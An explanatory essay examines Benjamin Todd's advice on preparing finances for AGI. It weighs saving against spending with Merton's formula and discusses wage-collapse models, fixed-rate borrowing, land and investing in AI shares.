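# Benjamin Todd's advice on preparing your finances and life for AGI

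## What Todd advises, and why wages might matter less

Benjamin Todd writes about careers and artificial intelligence. He and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, and Todd ran it for ten years. By July 2026 he was its president, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). In recent years he has written mostly about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay.

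Part of that writing advises individuals on money and life plans. Most households live on income from work. Todd thinks AGI could make that income much less important and capital much more important. Capital here means machines, buildings, chips and land, as well as shares and other financial claims on them. Someone who expects this shift has a reason to turn wages into assets while they can still earn them.

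### The recommendations

The advice first appeared on December 22, 2024, in Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024). Todd opened the essay by asking what happens if AGI arrives within a couple of years and sets off an explosion in science and technology. He went over the same ground with the interviewer Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute released on August 15, 2025. The two probably recorded it around March. The phrase "around now in March" comes up in the conversation, and both speakers treat OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model still to come. Between them, the essay and the podcast contain six main recommendations:

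- Find informed people: get to know a few who follow AI closely, and read those who have been right before.
- Save more money than you otherwise would.
- Invest it, since the building of AI infrastructure could make returns on capital very high.
- Consider citizenship of a country that is likely to hold a lot of AI wealth.
- Build resilience through ordinary things such as exercise, friends, a good therapist and perhaps a home in the countryside.
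- Put time-sensitive goals first, and postpone whatever AI will do much better in five years.

Docker objected to the whole list on the grounds that AGI might change the world so much that nothing a person does beforehand matters. Todd knows a version of this as "death or abundance", the view that either everyone dies or everyone is so rich that savings don't matter. He granted that it might be true, but replied that a person should plan for the scenarios in which their actions change the outcome, and can ignore the others unless those make up something like 99% of the probability.

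This reasoning is sound for much of the list. If knowing informed people helps in some futures and makes no difference in the rest, the decision depends only on the futures where it helps. Saving is different because it means giving something up in every future. Someone who skips holidays for five years and then dies in a catastrophe has lost the holidays. Scenarios where saving turns out to be useless therefore still count against it, in proportion to their probability. Todd accepts this, but uses a formal saving model to argue that the effect on how much to spend is small.

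### Seven years, or much longer

The advice is urgent because of a forecast about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so that progress accelerates. Docker paraphrased the essay as predicting that the explosion will probably begin within seven years (by the end of 2031) and, if it doesn't, will take much longer. Todd defended the claim on the podcast. Docker also cited a three-year interval, after which people should know much more about which of the two scenarios they are in.

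Todd says AI progress depends on computing power and the number of people doing AI research. Both have grown very fast, but he expects both to hit limits sometime between 2028 and 2032. He guessed that a leading training run would cost $10 billion to $30 billion in 2028. The next tenfold increase would cost over $100 billion, about a year of Google's profits. Data centers would use around 4% of US electricity in 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% and require many new power stations. Chipmakers have so far made room for AI chips by displacing phone chips from the most advanced production lines. Once AI chips fill those lines, making more will require new factories.

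So either AI becomes good enough to do AI research while the inputs are still growing, or they level off first and the yearly chance of a breakthrough falls as a result. Todd allowed that a wholly new technique could arrive at any time, but thought that this too depends on how many people are looking for one. He put the chance that automated research would become self-reinforcing at roughly fifty-fifty, partly because a larger research workforce, human or artificial, would still have to share the same chips.

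By May 2026 Todd had divided the forecast into three scenarios, which he described in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In the fastest, the AI companies are right about their own progress, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In a slower one, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, scaling becomes too expensive and progress plateaus, potentially for several decades. Todd was "pretty shocked" that forecasters he respected gave a 10% chance of automated AI research within 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

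Todd had heard much the same from staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who felt that AI tools were doing more and more of their work independently and extrapolated that trend a few years ahead. Once an AI agent can do AI research by itself, he told 80,000 Hours, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, which would expand the research workforce about a thousandfold. Chips for experiments would still be limited, but he cited an estimate by the research group Forethought that five years of AI progress in one year is quite plausible.

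The impressions of lab staff are weak evidence that such a leap is close, because AI can take over a large share of a lab's work without making the lab much faster. Suppose AI completely took over a quarter of the work and the researchers moved to the other three quarters. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and by less wherever experiments have to wait for chips. The thousandfold workforce requires AI that can also do the last, hardest part of the research, and we can't tell when that will happen from a trend in the easier parts.

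### How AI could push wages down

Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, so the claim that AGI is different needs an argument. Barnett (2025) gives one in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett uses "AGI" to mean technology that can replace workers in every task, including physical ones, which is a broader definition than Todd's advice requires.

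The argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and the exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the marginal product of labor (the extra output from one more unit of labor), which here is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is below 1, the wage falls as L grows and rises with K and A. An AI that can do a worker's job counts as more L. Companies can add such AIs about as fast as they can make chips, while railways and factories take years to build, so labor could grow faster than the capital it works with.

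A hypothetical example shows how much depends on what else grows. In it, a is 0.6, close to labor's actual share of income in rich countries, b is 0.4, and the number of human workers stays constant.

| What grows | Human wage, compared with before | Total output | Human wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Labor tenfold, through AI | 0.4 | 4 | 6% |
| Labor and capital, both tenfold | 1 | 10 | 6% |
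| Labor tenfold, technology 2.5-fold | 1 | 10 | 6% |

Human pay collapses only when AI labor grows but capital and technology don't. Barnett expects all three to grow, since AIs could build infrastructure and do research, and thinks wages may well stay high or rise for many years after AGI. But the last column falls to 6% in every case. "Wages will matter less" can therefore mean either that pay falls or that it holds steady while nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the AIs and the machines. Owning capital is attractive in both cases, but people would need savings to get by only if pay falls.

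For the long run, Barnett adds land, or any other input that investment cannot increase. Even if labor and capital grow together, each worker then has less land to work with, so the wage falls. The effect is small at first. If land has an exponent of 0.1, taken from capital's share, labor and capital must both grow a thousandfold before the wage halves. Better technology could offset this for a long time, but Barnett doubts it could do so forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages fall, and human subsistence no longer limits how far. In a human economy, starvation eventually shrinks the workforce and pushes pay back up to subsistence, but AIs need only energy and hardware, which may cost less than feeding a person.

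Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal judgments, not results of the equation. A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they give up less than an AI would by doing it. Barnett agrees, but points out that this only guarantees people some job to do, without setting a lower limit on what it pays.

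Epoch AI has also built a model, *GATE* (2025), that follows the transition year by year. It combines an account of how computing power produces more capable AI with a model of economic growth that includes investment, and users can change the assumptions. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* describes a run in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. In that run, wages rise tenfold until about 2037 and then crash to zero. Wages rise because production needs many tasks done together. As AI makes most of them cheap, the few that still need people limit production, and employers bid for the people who can do them. Employers stop bidding once AI can do those tasks too.

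The crash depends on that last task being automated. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, which Todd wrote in June 2025, notes that if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely. Because one percentage point decides whether wages crash or grow without limit, the model is a poor guide to what anyone will earn in 2040. It does explain Todd's career advice, which is to stay a step ahead of automation, earn well while human work is the bottleneck, and save the money. But it also weakens the case for hurrying to save, since a worker whose pay rises tenfold could save far more in 2036 than in 2026, though some workers may not get that rise.

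People who debate the economics of AGI often argue that it would shift leverage from workers to people with money. Today, even rich employers struggle to buy talent, because it's hard to tell who is good, and the best people are few and often care about things other than money. Employers could copy a good AI worker as many times as the available chips allow, so money would buy results much more reliably. Workers would lose leverage over firms and governments, because a strike does little damage when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Governments could still make generous payments, but these would depend on goodwill, whereas wages depend on an employer's need. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd mentions relying less on government redistribution as a reason to save.

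### Why wages might hold up

Todd himself gives considerable weight to the other side. His favorite example is the cash machine. After American banks installed cash machines, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened so many more that total teller employment rose for about two decades. It peaked in 2008, then fell as online banking took over much more of the job. In the May 2026 interview, hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, he added the example of radiologists. People have predicted for years that radiologists would lose their jobs, yet their employment is up and their US pay averages around $500,000, because reading images takes only about a third of their time.

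Those cases involve partial automation, and the harder question is what remains if AI can do everything. The economist Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, proposed an answer on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. Imas expects human involvement to become scarce and valuable in the "relational sector", Imas's term for goods and services that are worth more to the buyer because a person took part. This could cover far more than ballet. If AI handled all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, the doctor might still earn a living by delivering the news and supporting the patient.

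Imas has some experimental evidence. Participants bid real money for an art print, and paid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they were told there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that the premium for human work may shrink when that work is produced at scale. Findings about art prints may not apply to a national economy, and Imas said economists lack the data to know how many jobs work like this.

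Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, disagreed in the same conversation. Trammell gave the example of an imaginary Mongolian economist in 1400 who foresees automation and reasons that people will soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share of income that goes to singers stayed negligible. Trammell's best guess is that this will happen again, but that it could go either way. The outcome depends on whether people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can supply new kinds of them. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save the most, so their tastes could come to dominate the economy even if most people prefer human company.

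They were arguing about the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages. Pay can be high even when that share is small. If the share fell from 60% to 6% while output per person grew a hundredfold, the average wage would still rise tenfold.

So far the labor share has barely moved. Patel put it at about 60%, and Imas called its stability since the Industrial Revolution incredibly surprising. Some economists see a decline over the past 20 to 30 years, which others attribute to changes in accounting. Trammell doubted that we can infer much about AGI from this record, because no industry has yet automated its whole supply chain. Even in computers and electronics, about half of the value comes from human labor somewhere in that chain.

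The job market looked healthy too. Imas said in June 2026 that employment among Americans of prime working age was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000, and that "you really have to squint" to see any effect of AI in the analyses of Yale's Budget Lab. Hiring of junior software developers had fallen a little below trend. These figures are consistent with pessimistic long-run forecasts. Barnett expects wages to hold up for years after AGI arrives, and in *GATE* they climb for a decade before they crash.

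## Saving more or spending more

While pay is still good, a worker who takes Todd's forecast seriously could save more, or spend more because everybody may be dead or rich in a few years. Todd recommends saving. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he supported this with arguments about mistakes, investment returns and what money will buy.

Todd argues that saving too little is a worse mistake than saving too much. Someone who spends all their savings because they expect AGI soon will have no pension if they turn out to be wrong. Spending 20% more each year for the next five years might pay for an extra holiday, but it would add little to Todd's wellbeing. He also thinks capital will be so scarce during the AI building boom that a dollar saved now could become 100 dollars or more after an intelligence explosion. Future money may also buy things that nobody can buy today, such as technology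 that extends healthy life, and many people would want as many extra years as they could afford.

The argument about mistakes compares a huge error with a small one. If someone spends an extra $8,000 a year for five years and AGI never comes, they give up savings that would have grown to about $89,000 thirty years from now at a real interest rate of 3% (the yearly return on safe lending after inflation). That would have provided roughly $3,600 a year in retirement, a real loss but much smaller than the loss of having no pension. The argument is a good reason not to spend everything, but it doesn't justify saving more than one would have saved in a world without AI.

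### Merton's rule

Todd said that a formal model leads to a similar conclusion. In Merton's portfolio problem, named after the economist Robert Merton, a person decides each year how much of their wealth to spend and how much to hold in risky assets, so as to get the most wellbeing over a lifetime. If all the assets are safe, the best plan is to spend the same share of wealth every year:

share spent = [ρ + h + (γ − 1)r] / γ

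Here r is the real interest rate. Time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the person discounts future wellbeing. The hazard rate, h, is the yearly chance that savings stop mattering because of death or abundance. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra money loses value as a person gets richer. When γ is 2, doubling someone's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

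With γ = 2, ρ = 2%, r = 3% and no hazard, the person spends 2.5% of their wealth each year. A hazard of 3% a year raises this to 4%.

Todd said in summary that even a large allowance for money becoming useless only justifies spending "1% or 2% more" than normal. He didn't say 1% or 2% of what. If he meant percentage points of wealth, his figure fits the example, in which spending rises 1.5 points, from 2.5% to 4%. But that is a substantial increase of 60%, from $25,000 a year to $40,000 for someone with $1 million. If he meant 1% or 2% more than the person's usual spending, the hazard would have to be between 0.05% and 0.1% a year, which is too low for anyone who expects AGI soon and expects it to make money useless.

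A hazard of 3% a year adds up to only about 19% over seven years. If someone thinks there's an even chance of death or abundance within seven years, h is about 10%, and the share spent rises to 7.5%, three times the normal level. The formula still rules out spending everything, but under short timelines it implies much more spending than Todd suggested, before accounting for other considerations.

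High returns don't necessarily change this. If r rises to 20% and h stays at 3%, the share spent rises to 12.5%. A high return is a reason to save, because each saved dollar buys more later, but it is also a reason to spend more now, because it makes the saver richer over their whole life. The second effect is larger when γ is above 1, the two cancel when γ is 1, and the first is larger when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5 and the same 3% hazard, the share spent falls from 7% to 1% as r rises from 3% to 9%.

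Economists disagree about which case is realistic. They usually frame the question in terms of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending between years in response to interest rates and equals 1/γ in this model. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that macroeconomists tend to put it below 1 and financial economists above 1. His own estimates are below 1, which corresponds to a γ above 1. An investment boom is therefore a weak reason to save more, if nothing else changes.

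### Future wages are wealth too

The value of future pay probably would change. For most working people, future pay is the largest part of their wealth, and the formula applies to it too. At an interest rate of 3%, a salary of $50,000 a year that lasts forever is worth about $1.67 million today. If the salary shrinks by 10% a year, it is worth about $385,000.

The table applies the formula to someone with a $50,000 salary and no savings, using γ = 2, ρ = 2% and h = 3%. The third row is based on the run of *GATE* in which wages rise tenfold until 2037 and then crash.

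| What happens to the salary | Real return | Value of future pay today | Spent this year | Saved this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $50,000 | 3% | $1.67 million | $67,000 | −$17,000 |
| Shrinks 10% a year | 3% | $385,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Rises tenfold over 11 years, then stops | 3% | $1.73 million | $69,000 | −$19,000 |
| Stays at $50,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $31,000 | $19,000 |
| Shrinks 10% a year | 20% | $167,000 | $21,000 | $29,000 |

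The person would borrow $17,000 this year with a steady salary and ordinary returns, but save $35,000, or 70% of their pay, with a shrinking salary. Nothing else in the table changes the result as much. A salary decline of 1% a year stops the borrowing, and with any faster decline they would save.

Higher returns lead the worker with a steady salary to save, because a paycheck due in ten years is worth much less today if money can earn 20% in the meantime. But they lead the worker with a shrinking salary, and anyone who already lives off investments, to spend more.

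In the *GATE* row, the boom years make up for the crash, so the worker has about as much lifetime wealth as one with a steady job.

The dollar amounts are too simplified to take literally. The formula assumes a person who lives forever unless the hazard strikes, knows their future pay exactly, and can borrow against it. In practice, no bank would lend someone $17,000 every year against their wages in 2060, and few people could live on $15,000. The formula also leaves out pensions, taxes and welfare payments, and it keeps the hazard the same every year, whereas Todd expects the chance of a breakthrough to be high until about 2032 and then to fall. Real workers don't know whether their pay will collapse, and this uncertainty is a reason to save a bit more than someone who has the same average prospects but knows their future pay.

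### What a hundredfold return is worth

Suppose a person earns Todd's 100-fold return on their savings and, after AGI, spends x times as much as they do today. With γ = 2, each future dollar is worth 1/x² of a present one, so a dollar saved now is worth 100/x² of today's dollars. That is $100 if the person would be no richer than now, but only one cent if they would be 100 times richer anyway. Saving and spending are equally good at x = 10, so saving is better for people who expect to be less than ten times richer.

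Scott Alexander worked through a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass". If AI doesn't transform the economy, human labor won't be obsolete. If the economy grows 100-fold, anyone with $25,000 in the stock market today would have $2.5 million. This assumes that shares keep pace with growth, which is far from certain. Alexander thought that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune before the transformation would bring little more than pride.

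Together, the two calculations give a rough target for someone who now spends $50,000 a year, later loses all their wages, and lives on 4% of their wealth a year. With $25,000 saved today, they would later have $100,000 a year, twice their present spending, and one more dollar saved would be worth about 25 of today's dollars. With $125,000 saved, they would have $500,000 a year and reach the break-even point. If this future has only a one in four chance and savings are useless otherwise, break-even comes at $62,500. So $25,000 may be a little low, but Alexander seems right that the benefit of saving more falls quickly. These calculations support building a moderate cushion rather than saving as much as possible for decades.

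New goods could change that, because the value of a dollar falls as 1/x² only if extra money goes to less and less important things. Todd suggests asking, for each life goal, whether more money eventually stops helping. It probably does for comfort, but it might not for years of healthy life or for goals beyond one's own comfort.

Docker raised the same point with Halperin, who called it one of the two or three best objections to the view that expecting AGI should make people save less. Halperin replied that across 60 countries and several decades, faster growth has gone together with higher real interest rates, as one would expect if new goods hadn't done enough to keep money valuable. He also argued that with the economy growing 30% a year, people would be rich enough to buy life extension without having saved for it. But this assumes that a person's income rises with the economy, and people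 whose incomes don't rise are the ones who most need savings. The historical evidence is limited too. Even China's long boom, Halperin's example of remarkably fast sustained growth, averaged only about 10% a year over three decades, and Halperin knew of no definitive work on how much past growth came from new kinds of goods.

Docker hoped that such technologies would get cheap so quickly that poorer people would only have to wait a few years for them. That would make savings much less important for a thirty-year-old, but an eighty-year-old might not live that long.

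Redistribution could also take the place of savings. Alexander pointed out that if the economy grew 100-fold, charity and government could keep people without capital as well off as today by passing on just 1% of the wealth. In the United States, charity currently redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%. Alexander still thought savings were worth having for the transition, because people in the first industries to be automated might have a very bad time and run out of money before the growth reached them.

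Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether anyone should rely on this. One commenter argued that if today's political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, there's little reason to expect anyone to respect their property rights. On that view, savings matter only in a narrow range of futures. Another worried that once people had no labor to withhold, a government could cut payments to its political opponents. Savings may matter in more futures than the first commenter suggested, because plenty of governments today protect shareholders and pay very little to the unemployed, and it's easy to imagine a future government doing the same.

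### Taking the trip now

Some people who expect AGI within a decade disagree with Todd and think you should spend more now, for example on a family trip to Italy. They argue that if AGI goes well, you'll be so much richer in 2040 that the money you saved by staying home will hardly improve your life, and if it goes badly, you may be dead. On this view, people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar now rather than keep it until after 2050, though they should still have an emergency fund and stay out of debt.

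One objection is that $1,000 might grow into $1 million by 2040 and buy much better things than a holiday. Defenders of the trip answer that hardly anyone can expect such returns after allowing for catastrophes and government limits on what capital can buy. They add that as goods get cheaper, time becomes the scarce resource, as it already is for billionaires. This seems convincing for a single $7,500 trip, which won't decide whether someone gets through the transition, but less so as a rule for every dollar, because someone with no savings is in a different position from someone deciding whether to add to $100,000.

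A more radical view is that money will be practically worthless after AGI. Some people who believe this still want money just before AGI arrives, to donate to last-minute safety work. Others reply that money would remain a claim on whatever the AIs produce, and that people would still want scarce services from other people. In Merton's formula, the radical view amounts to a high hazard rate, and how much it matters depends on how likely the view is to be true.

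Economists have a more general version of the case for spending. People like to smooth consumption, meaning they move spending between years to keep their living standards even. Someone who expects to be rich later should spend more today, and so should someone who expects to die soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to test whether financial markets expect advanced AI. If most investors did, few would want to save and many would want to borrow, so real interest rates would be high. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so the economists concluded that either AGI is further off than that or markets are badly underestimating it.

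As personal advice, smoothing can support either spending more or saving more. Halperin's explanation assumes that "we all expect to be super rich next year", in which case saving makes little sense. But someone who expects their pay to disappear should spend less now. A worker can't tell from the argument which group they will be in.

One simple rule for retirement is to multiply what you would normally save by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. If that probability is 40% and you would normally save $10,000 a year, you would save $4,000. The flaw in this rule is that the pension is for the world without AGI, where you would need the full amount.

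Young people can correct the mistake, though. Saving $10,000 a year for 30 years at 3% gives about $476,000. Someone who saves $4,000 a year for the first ten years and then, if AGI hasn't arrived, switches to $10,000 ends up with about $352,000, or 74% as much. To catch up completely, they would have to save about $14,600 a year for the last 20 years, which is unpleasant but possible. The rule's bigger weakness is that it doesn't account for falling wages, and people who defend it make an exception for anyone who expects their job to be automated soon. If Todd is right about wages, that exception could cover most of the workforce.

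### A race to save

All of this ignores how one household's choices affect others. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled what happens if every household tries to become richer than the others. In the model, AI one day replaces all human workers, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and each household's share of those workers depends on its wealth when they arrive. In the main version, the shares are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labor.

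Households start out saving around 80% of the economy's output. The one-year interest rate is about 10% or 16%, depending on which of two AI forecasts households believe, compared with about 3% without the race. If every household instead receives an equal share of AI labor regardless of wealth, people consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down its capital because they expect to be rich. This spending fits the smoothing argument, but the incentive to secure a share of the income that replaces wages is enough to overturn it.

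The race is also futile. All the households are identical, so they all save the same amount and end up with the same share they would have had anyway, after years of needlessly low spending. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma.

Maresca calls the 80% figure "admittedly extreme", and it depends on the model's odd assumption that there is a fixed amount of AI labor, which households receive once, according to their wealth on a single day. In reality, companies could run more AI workers as they made more chips, and investors could buy shares in those companies later. Critics also object that the extra saving wouldn't be wasted, because it would pay for data centers and bring the benefits of AI sooner. Maresca takes the arrival date as given but acknowledges that it probably depends on investment.

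Maresca's model assumes that all households have the same beliefs. Still, it suggests that if only a few people expect AGI, those who save early can get ahead, then lose that advantage as everyone else comes to expect AGI too.

Early savers' returns in the meantime may depend a lot on how they invest. A later paper by Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that households are all alike. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero, while the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Someone who followed Todd's advice to save but put the money in government bonds would then miss almost all of the boom.

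## Which assets to own

Todd has been more specific about how much to save than about what to buy. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he argued for owning capital in general and named no companies. A machine-written summary of his 2024 essay lists two further ideas for an AGI boom, "targeted investments" and long-term debt at a fixed interest rate.

Todd's own portfolio is the best clue to what he meant by targeted investments. In May 2024, about half of his shares were in AI companies, especially chip makers, because he thought the market was underpricing AI's long-term impact (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*). He didn't tell readers to copy him.

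### Borrowing at a fixed rate

The case for debt depends on interest rates rising, as Chow and colleagues expect if AGI approaches. If rates do rise, someone who has already borrowed at a fixed rate keeps paying the old, lower rate.

A person who borrows $300,000 for 30 years at 5% pays about $19,500 a year. If rates then rise to 10%, they could cover every remaining payment by putting $184,000 into safe bonds, so the debt has in effect shrunk by $116,000. If rates fall instead, an American homeowner can usually repay the loan early and take out a cheaper one. That protection matters because, in Maresca's later paper, AGI pushes the return on safe assets down to nearly zero. Most British mortgages fix the rate for only a few years, so British borrowers would gain much less.

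The borrower only comes out ahead if they own something that earns the higher rate. If they spent the whole $300,000 on a house, higher rates may reduce its price, and the gain on the mortgage would offset only part of that loss. They also still owe $19,500 a year if they lose their job to AI. Debt is therefore a poor fit for Todd's worry about wages, unless the borrower has enough savings to make the payments without a salary.

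Professional investors can bet on higher rates more directly, by betting against long-term bonds, but they have to get the timing right. Readers of Chow and colleagues objected that such a bet pays off only once many other investors change their minds. One imagined waiting ten years to make an eight-figure fortune, with only three years of normal life left to enjoy it. Some bond traders say their market rarely reacts to events more than a year or two away. A homeowner can wait more comfortably, since they have somewhere to live in the meantime.

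### Land

Land is attractive because nobody can make more of it. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Docker asked whether that meant buying in San Francisco or in the middle of Arizona, where there's plenty of sun and room for factories. Todd answered that these are separate markets. The price of rural land would ultimately depend on how much solar energy falls on it and whether someone could put it to a more productive use. Land in a city center is a luxury good, so its price depends on whether people with AI wealth want to live there.

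Todd thought they quite likely would. Richer people may value leisure and company more, and land beside the River Seine is limited. But he also thought people might spread out, because the countryside becomes more appealing if nobody has to commute, transport is cheap, and robots can build a beautiful house anywhere.

The sunlight argument for rural land may take a long time to matter. Solar farms on less than 1% of US land could generate as much electricity as the country uses today, so demand would have to grow around a hundredfold before sunny land became scarce in general. Sites near power lines or data centers could gain value much sooner. City land could also gain value earlier, but that depends on the tastes of rich people and on planners continuing to restrict building. Both kinds of land usually come with a building, which cheap robot construction would make less valuable.

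### Why fast growth may not raise share prices

Shares let investors own part of a booming economy, but their price, like that of every asset, depends on real interest rates. Chow and colleagues explain that this is because a price is today's value of future payments. When rates go up, payments in the distant future are worth less today.

A standard formula for the price of the whole stock market is P = D/(r − g), where D is this year's dividends, g is how fast they grow, and r is the interest rate. In a simple model without risk, r = ρ + γg. People want some interest because they're impatient (ρ), and more if they expect to be richer later (γg). Putting the two equations together gives:

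P = D / [ρ + (γ − 1)g]

A version of this formula that circulated in 2023 had 1 − γ in place of γ − 1, which reverses the result.

If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, shares cost about 33 times dividends when growth is 2%, but only 9 times when growth is 10%. If γ is 1, they cost 100 times dividends at either growth rate. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. So the effect of an AI boom on share prices depends on γ, which economists also disagree about when they discuss saving.

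In the γ = 2 example, shareholders lose 73% when investors realize that fast growth is coming. They then earn 21% a year and recover their losses in about seven years. This is terrible for someone about to retire, but good for a young worker who buys most of their shares after the fall.

Profits could also grow faster than the economy if income shifts from workers to owners. If the labor share fell from 60% to 6%, as in the earlier wage example, and dividends rose in line with capital's share, dividends would be 2.35 times higher. Shares would then be worth about 21 times the old dividends, still well below 33. This formula is too simple to forecast actual prices, since it assumes that growth stays constant forever and that investors know it in advance. Historically, share valuations have followed long-run interest rates only loosely, partly because rates can rise for different reasons, and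 a rise caused by impatience hurts shares much more than one caused by growth.

In 2023 a reader asked Chow and colleagues whether someone who expects rates to rise should own less of everything that pays off far in the future, including shares. Merton's portfolio problem also gives the share of wealth to hold in risky assets, (μ − r)/(γσ²), where μ is the expected return on those assets and σ is their volatility, meaning how much their returns vary from year to year. A higher safe rate, r, reduces this share unless risky returns also rise, and higher volatility reduces it too. The reader concluded that the possibility of an AI boom was probably a reason to hold fewer risky assets.

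One of the economists agreed that bad news for bonds isn't automatically a reason to buy shares. An investor could instead buy short-term bonds or invest less. But the economist doubted that investors should necessarily take less risk overall, since the best portfolio might include a bet against long-term bonds.

The formula gives very different answers depending on the assumptions. The table uses γ = 2 and hypothetical returns, except for the gap between risky and safe returns in the last row, which comes from Maresca's later paper.

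| Scenario | Risky return | Safe return | Volatility | Share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 7% | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| Both returns rise, with more volatility | 10% | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Only the safe return rises, with more volatility | 7% | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| Safe return falls, risky return soars | 20% | 0% | 25% | 160% |

In the last row, the investor borrows money to buy more shares. So to choose between shares and cash, an investor who expects AGI also needs to estimate how much more shares will earn than safe assets, and economists' models produce different estimates.

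### Owning more AI shares than the index

The formula describes the stock market as a whole, and AI companies could do well even if other companies don't. In a comment under his article on a possible crash, Todd argued that if transformative AI began to arrive, AI companies might go from 5% of a stock index to more than 50%. If they reached 50% while the index stayed flat, $100 in AI shares would become $1,000, and $100 in other companies would shrink to about $53. Todd reckoned that an investor who held only the index would give up over 90% of the possible return.

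The tenfold gain depends on starting from 5%. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, noted that seven big technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, already made up around 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those count as AI companies and their share rises to 60%, they double relative to the index. AI companies' share can also rise because new ones join the index, which doesn't benefit people who own the old ones.

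This argument gets weaker as AI companies grow. At a May 2026 conference session, published as the Milken Institute's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a panelist said that all of the world's ten biggest companies build chips except Saudi Aramco, an oil company. This is a generous way to count AI companies, but an ordinary index fund now clearly contains a lot of AI. Companies that already make up 40% of an index can beat it by at most 2.5 times, even if everything else in it becomes worthless.

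To gain from extra AI shares, an investor also needs the market to be too pessimistic about AI. In *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (May 2024), Todd estimated what investors already expected. He calculated that Nvidia's share price made sense if yearly sales of AI chips reached about $200 billion by 2027. Other hardware and electricity would add 80% to the cost of the chips, and the AI companies' staff would add 40% to that total. AI software would then have to earn about $500 billion a year to avoid losses, or $800 billion to make normal profits.

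Readers objected that he couldn't infer all this from one share price. A share price reflects profits over many years, so the same price could fit fast growth until 2027 or slower growth until 2035. Todd agreed that other scenarios would also fit, and described his as a plausible one.

Chip sales then grew faster than analysts had expected. One of Todd's readers cited forecasts that Nvidia's revenue would be $110 billion in the year to January 2025 and $138 billion in the year after. Nvidia reported about $130 billion and then more than $200 billion. Its shares lost over a third of their value between January and April 2025, but by October it had become the first company worth $5 trillion, more than twice its value when Todd wrote.

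Todd's other question was whether AI software would earn enough to pay for the chips, and the amounts are now much larger. The panelist at the Milken Institute event spoke of a trillion dollars going into chips, data centers, power and cloud computing. By Todd's 2024 ratios, each trillion of this spending has to bring in about $1.4 trillion of revenue to avoid losses and $2.2 trillion to earn normal profits.

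### The risk of a crash

Todd expected AI to be valuable but thought AI shares could still crash. In May 2024 he pointed out that Nvidia had fallen 60% in 2022. Option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move, implied roughly a 15% chance that the stock would fall by more than half within a year. He thought investors could sell if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year.

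A reader replied that the traders who set those option prices must already know about booms and busts. Todd agreed that the prices probably reflected that risk, but said he trusts markets less to price in big booms and busts across whole asset classes than to price similar companies relative to each other.

The same disagreement came up over COVID-19 when people discussed the paper by Chow and colleagues. The Dow Jones index of American shares began its crash on February 20, 2020. One commenter, whose household had discussed stocking up on supplies two weeks earlier, thought the market had been slow to react. Another found that February 21 was the first day when at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally. Anticipating the crash helped only people who also sold and bought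 back at the right time. Someone who bought American shares on the day the crash began and kept them was up about 20% three years later.

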